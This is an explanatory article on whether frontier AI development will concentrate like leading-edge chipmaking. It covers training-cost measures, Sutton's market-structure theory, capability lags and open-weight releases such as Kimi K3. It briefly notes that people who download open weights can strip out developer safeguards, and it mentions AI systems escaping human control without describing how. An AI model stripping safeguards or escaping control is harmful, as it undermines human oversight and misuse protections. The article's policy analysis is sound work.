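# Frontier AI training compared with chip fabrication: capital, supply chains and the speed of diffusion

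## What is being compared and why forecasters compare it

Frontier AI training produces the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Chip fabrication produces processors on silicon wafers, including those used to train and run AI models. Both require enormous sums of money and rare skill. Only a handful of firms still make the most advanced chips. Forecasters disagree about whether AI development will also narrow to a few firms or whether later developers will keep reaching each new level of capability within months of the leaders.

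Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described the market for AI models as fiercely competitive and the market for the chips they run on as highly concentrated, with near-monopolists in chip design, manufacturing equipment and fabrication. They also saw economies of scale in AI that might later concentrate the model market. Chipmaking therefore shows one possible future for AI, and the debate is over whether the forces that concentrated chipmaking also operate in AI.

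### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts these numbers through arithmetic that is mostly multiplication and addition over enormous tables, as Arena Magazine explains. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so training compute is a rough measure of capability. The research group Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold for this reason.

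Work on a model starts long before the final training run, which produces the version that is released. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a company first runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data (training material that other models write), tests which ideas deserve a full-size attempt, and trains whole models that it never releases.

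That run has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing and other data, and picks up much general knowledge as it does. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described the same two stages in a 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. Reinforcement learning has grown in importance. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI credited it with much of the recent progress in mathematics and software engineering.

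A developer can then release the model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other software. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone download, run and alter it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that the choice has large consequences. A developer that serves its model through an API can charge for it and block misuse, but once it has published the weights it cannot take them back.

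### How a leading-edge chip is made

Chipmaking is divided among several kinds of company. Design firms such as Nvidia draw the circuits and own no factories. Foundries manufacture other companies' designs, and the most important foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Their factories, called fabs, build up the circuits on silicon wafers by depositing, patterning and etching one thin layer after another. A third group of companies, including ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, makes the machines for this work (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Thoughts on the AI buildout*).

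Chip manufacturing advances in generations of process, called nodes. The leading-edge node is the most advanced one in volume production. TSMC launched its 5nm node in 2020 and its 3nm node in 2022. A firm that leads at one node has to pay again for the next, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that competition starts afresh at each one. Similarly, an AI developer with the best model this year must train another to have the best model next year.

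An ICLE white paper gives the economic reasons why design firms don't build their own fabs. A foundry serves many customers whose orders peak at different times, so its expensive machines stay busy and the customers share the cost of research. Designers also get manufacturing technology that only giants like Intel could once afford. The largest cloud and AI companies now have enough demand to design their own chips and can work directly with TSMC, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Whether "AI will go the way of chips" therefore depends on which part of the chip industry is meant. The price of a fab cannot directly explain Nvidia's dominance in AI processors, because Nvidia doesn't own one. Forecasters are interested in the comparison with fabrication at the leading-edge node.

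The two activities are also part of the same supply chain. Cloud companies have told TSMC that the supply of its chips limits them more than electric power does, according to TSMC remarks quoted in the technology newsletter Stratechery. A shortage of chips could keep newcomers out of AI even if training a model were nothing like running a fab. A forecaster who observes few AI developers would therefore have to work out whether the reason is a chip shortage or a similarity between training and fabrication.

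### Four sums that people call "the cost of training"

Statements about what it costs to train a model may refer to any of four sums, and these differ greatly in size.

The cost of the final training run is usually the smallest. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate it from the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. Chips lose value as better ones appear. If *V* is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of servers and networking, *H* is the number of chip-hours the run takes, and *d* is the yearly rate at which such hardware loses value, then

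$$\text{hardware cost of the run} \approx V \times \frac{H}{365 \times 24} \times d$$

and electricity comes on top. A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. It tends to give higher figures, because frontier developers mostly own their hardware or rent it on private terms.

Yearly spending on R&D compute is a broader measure that covers all the computing a company uses for research and training, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models as well as final runs. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up less than half of this spending at all three companies they examined. They measured dollars, which do not convert neatly into operations because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a latecomer that learns this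 from the leaders might avoid much of the spending, but three companies are too few to show whether latecomers do so in practice.

The hardware purchase price is the price of buying the whole cluster of chips. Cottier and colleagues consider it a better guide to barriers to entry and financial risk than the cost of a training run. It is far larger than the cost of a run because the cluster is used for other work afterwards. The price of a fab is also a purchase price, so it is more comparable to the price of a cluster than to the cost of a final training run, which includes only a few months' wear on the hardware.

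Long-term computing commitments are the largest of these sums and the least clearly defined. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so a developer has to sign contracts based on a guess about future demand. The contracts can run for several years, and a headline total covers the full term. Much of the capacity will serve customers rather than train models. According to Amodei, a company first fixes its amount of compute, and demand then determines how much is left for research. Fortune (2026) reported his warning in the same interview that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

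Chipmakers face a similar gamble. According to an account quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025), they must commit the money for a fab years before they can be certain of demand. AI developers may be moving closer to that position as they grow. Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow because larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain.

None of the four sums includes salaries, although Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff was a substantial part of the cost of developing the models they studied in detail.

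Two further terms help in comparing the industries. Capital intensity is capital spending relative to revenue. It is a poor guide to the absolute sum a newcomer needs, which can be huge even when it is small relative to established firms' revenues. It can also mislead when companies rent. The Chinese developer MiniMax, for example, uses only cloud services for its R&D compute, so the capital spending behind its models appears in the cloud companies' accounts. A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover by selling or reusing what it bought. Spending on chips is only partly sunk, since the owner can use them to serve customers or sell them at a discount, but money spent on computing for a failed experiment cannot be recovered. A firm that can recover much of its outlay risks less by entering an industry.

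### Spread among developers and adoption by users

"Diffusion" has two meanings in this debate, and both occur in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Amodei uses "economic diffusion" when discussing how long customers will take to adopt and pay for a powerful model. He compares this with the polio vaccine, which has existed for decades and still hasn't reached everyone who needs it. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that the AI industry is "structurally diffusive", meaning that the methods for making models spread quickly from one developer to another.

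The comparison with chip fabrication is about how many companies can make a model, rather than how many people use it. A model could have a billion users even if only one company could make it, much as billions of people carry chips that very few firms can produce. A dozen companies could also learn to train a certain kind of model before many businesses find a use for it. Adoption still matters indirectly, because revenue from users pays for the next round of compute.

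People who download an open-weight model have its capabilities and can remove the developer's safeguards, though they have not learned to make such a model and may be unable to train its successor. Counting the companies that can train a frontier model will therefore understate how many people have a given capability.

The usual measure of spread among developers is the capability lag, the time between a leading developer reaching a capability level and a later developer reaching it. Researchers choose a level, such as a score on a test, and compare the dates when each developer first passed it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Most published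 figures are backward-looking. *How far behind are open models?* adds that even a clean measurement is hard to assign to a date, because the leader and the follower passed the mark at different times.

The lag also depends on the skill being measured. Epoch AI reports a general lag for open-weight models, in both months and index points, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists studies with separate results for cybersecurity and for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, and not all the lags are the same. The lag for open-weight models may also differ from the lag for all later developers, since some of them don't release their weights.

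### What turns on the answer

If very few companies can build a model with some dangerous capability, a government can deal with each of them individually. Pilz and colleagues expect such capabilities, for example in finding and exploiting software flaws, to appear first at the developers that spend most on compute. They conclude that overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who builds and receives AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it hinders good uses as well as bad ones. They want society to prepare for the capabilities too.

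The lag determines how much time there is to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the interval between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During it, power grid operators could improve their security, or health services could stockpile protective equipment. Toner also distinguishes policies about the frontier from policies about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. Frontier policies concern whoever has the best model at the time, and the cost of being that developer keeps rising. The cost of achieving a fixed capability falls quickly once somebody has demonstrated it. Whether advanced AI will stay expensive therefore depends on which is meant, and people who argue about it without specifying can easily misunderstand each other. Toner does not claim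 that the buffer will always be long enough, and the argument does not cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel suggested to Amodei that a developer that stopped training new models would soon lose its profit margins, because customers will pay only for what they can't get elsewhere. If he is right, the length of a lead also affects whether developers can earn back the cost of a frontier model, and so whether investors will fund the next one. Amodei thought margins could last longer, because models differ in what they are good at and few newcomers could afford to enter.

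The question is hard because some companies are still in the race with a small fraction of the leaders' resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls them "compute-poor" and examines whether they can keep up. Forecasters give three main answers. Amodei expects "three, maybe four" firms to remain because entry requires so much capital and expertise, though he compares AI with cloud computing, not fabs. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis expect other labs to work out what each leader did and reproduce it, with only the length of the delay uncertain. Pilz and colleagues expect capabilities to spread while the biggest spenders keep a lasting lead, because the improvements that make an existing capability cheaper for everyone also let those spenders move on to the next one.

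## The case that frontier AI will concentrate as chipmaking did

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra make the fullest case for concentration, but they have become more cautious about it. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration". By November 2024 they had revised the paper as *Concentrating Intelligence*, which says only that economies of scale "may create" such a tendency in the future. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead when they circulated their first draft in September 2023, but fourteen months later 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

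A frontier model costs a great deal to make, and each generation costs more than the last, but serving one more user is cheap by comparison. Buyers prefer the best model, so its developer earns the most revenue and can afford to build the next one. Firms that sell less fall behind, and only a few survive. Chipmakers left the leading edge as each new node became more expensive, and the argument is that AI developers will do the same. Some industry leaders think power has already concentrated. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said early that year that he was uneasy about how quickly this had happened, though he attributed it partly to chance.

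### A large bill before the first sale

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into three parts: a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to a particular use, and a variable cost for running it for customers, which is low for each request. The cost per user therefore falls as the number of users grows. One model can also edit text, plan holidays and check code, so its developer can spread the cost of pretraining over many industries.

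*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, reduces the developer's decision to one condition. Training a model is worthwhile if

$$(\tau - c)\,U \ge F$$

where *F* is the one-time training cost, *τ* is the price of a unit of usage, *c* is the cost of serving that unit, and *U* is the usage that the developer expects over the model's life, with later usage counted for less. Suppose that *F* is $4 billion and that the developer earns $4 above its serving cost on every million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). It must then sell a million billion tokens to break even. A second developer with an equally good model has to pay its own $4 billion and find buyers for another million billion tokens. The market has room for only so many developers, however good their models are.

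Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier models' final training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They warned that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 and that only the best-funded organizations could then pay for them. Some newcomers can raise a lot of money, however. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. A high cost of entry therefore keeps out small companies but not necessarily billionaires or technology giants.

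Serving users can also be expensive in total, even if each answer costs little. Amodei expects developers eventually to divide their compute about equally between training models and running them for customers, according to SmarterX, a website about AI in business. A software company can copy a word processor for almost nothing, but an AI developer needs roughly twice as many chips to serve twice as much usage. AI therefore has weaker economies of scale than ordinary software.

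### How many firms a market can support

In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton showed how costs of this kind limit the number of firms. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) sets out his simplest case, in which identical firms sell the same product, each firm decides how much to sell, and customers spend the same total, *S*, whatever the price. Economists call this Cournot competition with unit-elastic demand.

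If there are *N* firms, each has revenue of *S/N*. After paying the cost of serving its customers, each keeps a fraction 1/*N* of that revenue, because prices fall as the number of rivals rises. Each firm therefore has *S/N*² left to cover its fixed cost *F*. New firms enter until this sum only just covers the cost:

$$\frac{S}{N^2} = F \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}$$

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of the real market. Market size and the fixed cost are both yearly amounts, so a developer that trains a new model every year pays the fixed cost every year.

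| Market | Fixed cost per firm | Number of firms | Revenue per firm | Margin over serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | $20 billion | 20% |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 | $40 billion | 10% |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 | $80 billion | 20% |
| $400 billion | $25 billion | 4 | $100 billion | 25% |

A market four times as large supports only twice as many firms, because entrants push prices down and every firm then needs more sales to cover its fixed cost. Doubling the market adds about 40% more firms, as *Endogenous Market Structures and International Trade* notes for the same kind of competition. If the market and the fixed cost both quadruple, the number of firms stays the same. It falls only if the fixed cost grows faster than the market.

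Korinek and Vipra wrote that the number of developers a market of a given size can support "is shrinking fast". But they also expected the market to grow, and they could not tell whether investment needs or expected profits would rise faster. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing for its stock market listing. If the whole market had grown that fast while fixed costs grew 2.4-fold, it would have had room for more than twice as many firms. This probably overstates the room for newcomers, because Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI and its sales may have grown faster than the market, and because the 2.4-fold trend comes from models released before 2024.

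Sutton's larger contribution was to distinguish fixed costs set by technology from those that firms choose. A factory has to be a certain size to work efficiently, so its owner has little choice about what it costs. Sutton calls this an exogenous sunk cost. An endogenous sunk cost is extra money a firm chooses to spend on advertising or research so that customers will pay more for its product. In a small market, such spending doesn't pay. Above a critical size, better quality wins enough customers to justify the spending, rivals have to match it, and fixed costs escalate. The market can then become more concentrated as it grows. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the critical size is 1,000 units. The number of firms rises until the market reaches that size, then slowly falls.

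Sutton's theory sets a minimum level of concentration and does not predict an exact number of firms. He tested it on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the main endogenous cost was advertising. In a later book he extended it to technology, using a number called alpha to measure how much a firm can benefit from its research spending. *Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education, praised that book but found the evidence messier than the theory. *Market Structure* (Sutton 2007) reviews the research that grew out of Sutton's "bounds approach".

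Training a frontier model looks like an endogenous cost. A developer could train a weaker model for $1 billion, but it chooses to spend $10 billion because more compute predictably produces a better one. According to Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Korinek said in a 2024 talk that this predictability had enabled the investment. The cost of a leading-edge fab is only partly endogenous. A chipmaker chooses whether to compete at the next node, but once it does, the technology largely determines how much it must spend.

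Sutton's theory therefore predicts concentration in AI only if developers can keep the benefit of their spending. If outspending rivals gives a developer a better model that they can't match for years, alpha is high and budgets will escalate until few firms remain. If rivals can reproduce the model within months, the extra spending wins customers only briefly, so firms have less reason to raise their budgets.

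### Buyers who need the best model and buyers who don't

Fixed costs also escalate only if customers will pay for quality, and there is some evidence that they will. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by only about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when the company's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' concerns about data retention, so model quality may not be the whole explanation. Growth also remained very fast during the quarter in which the company had supposedly fallen behind.

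The usual reply is that many tasks need only a model that is good enough. Paul Roetzer writes in SmarterX that he doesn't need another generation of models to write emails and landing pages, and he expects cheap older chips and price competition from companies like Google to reduce margins. Amodei partly agrees. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that making a chatbot smarter no longer helps the average consumer much, but he thinks this is a limit of chatbots, not of AI models. He said advice to restart a computer might be worth a few cents, while a suggestion for improving a drug molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars to a pharmaceutical company.

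If both are right, there are two markets. Many firms could sell models for routine work, since the cost of making a good-enough model falls over time. But the developers of the best models would have to cover their costs from customers with hard problems, so *S* in Sutton's formula would include only those customers' spending. If they account for $100 billion of a $400 billion market and the fixed cost is $25 billion, the number of frontier developers falls from four to two. The good-enough reply is a strong argument that AI in general won't be concentrated in a few firms, but it counts against concentration at the frontier only if developers respond to the smaller market by spending less on each new model.

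### How revenue pays for the next model

Amodei used stylized numbers to show how an AI company can lose money even when every model it trains is profitable. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a lifetime profit of $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion that year on training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

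In this example the model's earnings cover less than a third of its successor's cost, and investors have to supply the rest. They are more likely to do so if the last model sold well. A developer with weak sales therefore has less money of its own and more trouble raising the rest, so a small lead could grow into a large one.

Anthropic depends heavily on investors. According to Parekh, it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit in that period, $974 million. In the first half of 2026 it raised $110.8 billion in financing, nearly seven times its revenue of $16.3 billion. Revenue is beginning to fund the next model, but so far it has mattered more for persuading investors, who could in principle back a newcomer before it has any customers.

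Amodei thinks spending on training will eventually have to level off, because compute is growing threefold a year and even an economy transformed by AI might grow by only 10% to 20%. He expects the few remaining firms then to earn moderate profits, as cloud companies do. A challenger with $100 billion would still need their expertise, and its entry would reduce the profits that had attracted it.

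The $4 billion model in Amodei's example has a gross margin of 75%. That is hard to get from Sutton's simple case, in which three identical firms would each have a margin of 33% and four would each have 25%. Amodei argues that models differ more than cloud services do, in style and even in the types of programming they do well. Those differences would have to be large and lasting to support such a high margin.

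A second feedback doesn't depend on money. Korinek and Vipra point out that a developer with better models can use them to speed up its own research. If further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly, the leader could keep widening its lead until it has a monopoly. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and it warns investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei also raised the opposite possibility, that if AI models can build other AI models, that ability might itself spread through the economy and leave no company with much of an advantage in anything.

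### Many large spenders and thin margins

In late 2024, the market did not seem to be heading for concentration. Korinek and Vipra found that users preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked one in only about 58% of comparisons. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with interchangeable products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer.

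Thin margins can't last if model sales have to pay for training, because they leave nothing to cover that fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra compare today's market with the early years of digital platforms, when many firms accepted losses in the hope of dominating later. Most eventually gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. The AI market could therefore still become concentrated, even though competition is fierce now. In an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek and Vipra urged policymakers to act quickly to prevent a "winner-take-all" outcome.

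The comparison with platforms is imperfect. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Amodei expects a small group of firms rather than a monopoly for the same reason. Korinek and Vipra still think habit makes customers slow to switch and user data helps improve models, though it isn't the main source of improvement.

Some developers can also survive without profits from their models. Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. In mid-2026 Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave as one reason Anthropic's lead over its rivals "could be fleeting". Sutton's formula assumes that firms leave when they can't cover their costs, but a large technology company that regards AI as essential to its other businesses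 may stay for years. The market could therefore hold more frontier developers than the formula predicts.

Large companies could also reduce competition by controlling what smaller developers need. In July 2024 the American, British and EU competition authorities raised concerns in a joint statement about concentrated control of AI's inputs and about partnerships between major firms. Korinek and Vipra shared these concerns because a cloud company that develops its own models can squeeze a rival that rents its computers. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Google's Gemini, has since committed about $161 billion to leases of Google's AI chips and about $115 billion to Google's cloud service, Parekh reports. Together these make up about a third of Anthropic's computing commitments.

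A market with few firms is not always bad for customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise because efficient firms win business. In Ford and Stern's example, prices rise as the number of firms falls, but quality rises faster, so customers get more for their money.

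## The case that frontier AI will spread quickly

People who expect frontier AI to spread quickly doubt that a developer can keep the benefit of its spending for long. They argue that once somebody has shown how to build a certain kind of model, others can rent chips and use the same method without repeating the experiments that failed. If the developer has published its weights, others don't need to train anything, because copying a file costs almost nothing. On this view, customers soon have several similar models and buy the cheapest, so the model becomes a commodity and alpha, in Sutton's terms, is low.

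### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, according to Fortune (2023). A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is an advantage that protects a company from competitors. The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) printed it in full on SemiAnalysis, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it.

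Sernau was reacting to an earlier leak. In February 2023 Meta had announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and within about a week the weights were on the internet. Hobbyists soon had LLaMA running on laptops and trained it to hold conversations. Many used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a far smaller set of corrections to them. Each set cost about $100 to train, and people could share and combine them. When users compared ChatGPT with Koala, a chat model that researchers at Berkeley had trained for $100, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

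Sernau thought secrecy was hopeless because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took their knowledge with them. Experiments had also become so cheap that people around the world could try ideas. He doubted that anyone would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and he expected open models to eventually overtake OpenAI's unless the company changed its policy.

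The weak point in the memo's argument was the $100, which paid only for adapting a model. Meta had already paid for the pretraining, so the hobbyists had not shown that they could produce a LLaMA cheaply. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, accepted that the memo was real but rejected its conclusions, in an interview quoted in *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*. More than three years later, open models still hadn't overtaken closed ones, which held the top four places in a September 2026 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But the next four models were open-weight, so Sernau was more nearly right to doubt that a lead would last.

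### Why a lead might not last

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made a more careful version of the argument in a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that closed source gives a company only a temporary moat, and that technology has no secrets but copying it takes time and money. In theory anyone could copy Nvidia's chips, he said, but in practice a new team would struggle to catch up. His argument therefore allows for long leads in some industries. An editor's note in the translation suggests that AI might differ from chip fabrication because a talented person in their twenties can contribute a new algorithm, whereas contributing to fabrication takes a doctorate and years in industry.

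Some methods spread quickly. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a design that stops a model's memory use from growing with the length of the text. By mid-2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had built a related design into its largest model, Kimi K3, and Alibaba had adopted one for its Qwen models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the institute Ai2, traces this history in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* and credits academics with much of the progress.

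Followers also save money on experiments, and the savings can be large because final runs take less than half of R&D compute spending in Denain and Wu's figures. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion, including $3 billion on the final run, and a follower can avoid four-fifths of the rest. The follower then needs $4.4 billion. Even a follower that avoided every experiment would need $3 billion for the same run, so knowing what works cannot by itself explain how some developers keep up on a small fraction of the leaders' money. Those developers also need cheaper computing or better algorithms.

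*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes another saving. The leading American developers pay enormous sums for new datasets and for simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Their followers, often Chinese, buy these later at a steep discount. Newcomers have been quick to use such advantages. Lambert (quoted in Willison, 2025) wrote that many Chinese companies had caught up with the best open models in only about six months, and that some of them had started after DeepSeek. Catching up with the best open models is easier than catching up with the best closed ones.

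Short leads should lower prices, and prices have fallen. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a GPT-4-class model fell to about a sixtieth of its earlier level in 45 months. In September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. According to an unconfirmed transcript of an investor meeting, published by The Low Down (2026), Liang expected no windfall profits for anyone and said that with so many companies making models, the gap between them comes down to "time and cost". He also expected only three or four serious competitors to remain in China. A market with few firms can therefore still have thin margins, as in the Bertrand competition that Korinek and Vipra described.

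Lambert accepts that open models reduce the leaders' profits and make investors less willing to fund them, which slows progress at the frontier. He welcomes the delay because it gives society more time to solve problems, and he still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies. The commodity argument therefore requires only that followers catch up soon enough to push down the leader's prices, not that they overtake it.

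Open models have so far only partly eroded the returns on closed ones. Mozilla reported that open models accounted for roughly a third of AI usage in mid-2026 but only 4% of revenue. If both figures describe the same market, closed models earned about twelve times as much per unit of use. This is partly because companies can run open models on their own machines without paying the developer. But many customers were evidently willing to pay far more for a closed model, which they wouldn't do if models were a commodity. Open models' prices can also rise. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, the first such increase by an open developer that Mozilla recorded.

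### Copying weights and copying a fab

If a leading-edge fab's complete process documents and a frontier model's weights both appeared online, an outsider would get very different things from each.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its 1.56 terabytes of files fit on an ordinary hard drive. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), seven companies were already selling access to it that day. Free software for running it came out at the same time, though vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) shows that the programmers had prepared for the release. An independent programmer sped up part of Moonshot's published code, and the vLLM team tested the improvement within a day.

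Hyperstack, a cloud company, repeated the exercise on older chips and described it in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Its staff took about half an hour to download the files onto four machines with a total of 32 Nvidia H100 chips. The model was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after they started the software. Renting all four machines cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. An outsider with a credit card and some engineering skill could therefore have had a near-frontier model by the next evening and begun adapting it to a particular use.

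The outsider with the fab documents would have a process recipe that lists hundreds of steps, with settings such as gas flow and pressure for each. To use it, the outsider would need a suitable building, the machines and materials, and engineers who could adjust the settings until enough of the chips worked. An established chipmaker could use the documents sooner, but would still have to adapt them to its own equipment.

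South Korean prosecutors allege that a Samsung researcher copied out about 600 steps of a memory-chip process by hand and that the notes reached CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) reports that Samsung had spent five years and about $1.1 billion developing the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* explains that the copied steps could save a great deal of time and money, but that CXMT would still have had to adjust and validate them. CXMT began mass production of comparable memory seven years after its founding. That is far longer than eleven minutes, though it is a poor estimate of how long a chipmaker needs after receiving the documents, because CXMT was building a company at the same time and allegedly took technology from a second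 firm in 2020.

Taiwan's TSMC had a similar dispute with SMIC, China's largest foundry. TSMC produced an email in which an SMIC officer asked a TSMC employee for six process flows because "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation." A jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims (LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*). Yet the head of the machine maker ASML said Chinese chipmakers were 10 to 15 years behind because they can't buy its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits (Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*). Stealing the machine's design wouldn't be simple either. An informed source told Tom's Hardware that no single detailed blueprint exists, and the parts come from thousands of suppliers.

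The comparison is a little unfair to fabs, however, because weights are a finished product, whereas process documents are instructions for making one. The closer counterpart to those documents would be a developer's training data, code and records of past experiments, which developers seldom publish in full. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026) reports that Moonshot released a technical report and some of its infrastructure with K3, but Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe.

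Someone with a complete training recipe would still need a huge number of chips and probably months of work. In this respect training is closer to chip fabrication, but the chips used for training are general-purpose and can be rented, while a fab's machines are specialized and have to be bought. A developer also has to succeed only once, because everyone can then use copies of the same weights, whereas a fab has to make every chip separately. Fast copying of weights is therefore strong evidence that people will gain access to capabilities quickly, but weaker evidence that many companies will be able to create them.

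### Whether firms will keep publishing weights

Publishing weights is voluntary, and the reasons for doing it may not last. Lambert raises this objection himself in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, from March 2026, writing that very few businesses have a financial reason to build open models. Nvidia has one, because people who use open models buy chips. Other companies must justify spending billions of dollars on something they give away. The supply had also become narrow. By February 2026, all the open models attracting attention came from China, whereas previously they had nearly always been Meta's (Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*).

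The advocates reply that publishing a model's weights can make commercial sense for a company without enough chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets other companies use their own computers to distribute the model. Moonshot can still sell access itself, as DeepSeek does. In the leaked investor meeting, Liang reportedly gave a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepSeek's 2026 business revenue (ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*).

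Free access may narrow even if the files stay online. K3's license requires companies that sell access to models to sign an agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. These agreements could help Moonshot afford to publish its models for longer, but they would also let it limit the competition that makes a model a commodity.

More companies may also publish open models in future. Meta released a new open-weight model in August 2026 and promised others, and Amazon's Ergo was among the models that Lambert (2026) discussed in a December podcast. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed that July by more than 200 companies and organizations, urged the US government to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed it but keep their best models closed, so signing doesn't mean a company will publish a frontier model.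 Lambert expects governments that don't want to depend on one foreign supplier to help pay for open models. He also predicted, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), that Chinese developers could run into funding trouble before the end of the year, which would affect their models three to nine months later.

If developers stopped publishing weights, the existing ones would remain available but slowly become outdated. Competitors could still train their own closed models, which Liang's argument depends on. Ordinary users could no longer run and alter the newest models themselves, but they might still have several developers to buy from.

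### What a copy leaves out

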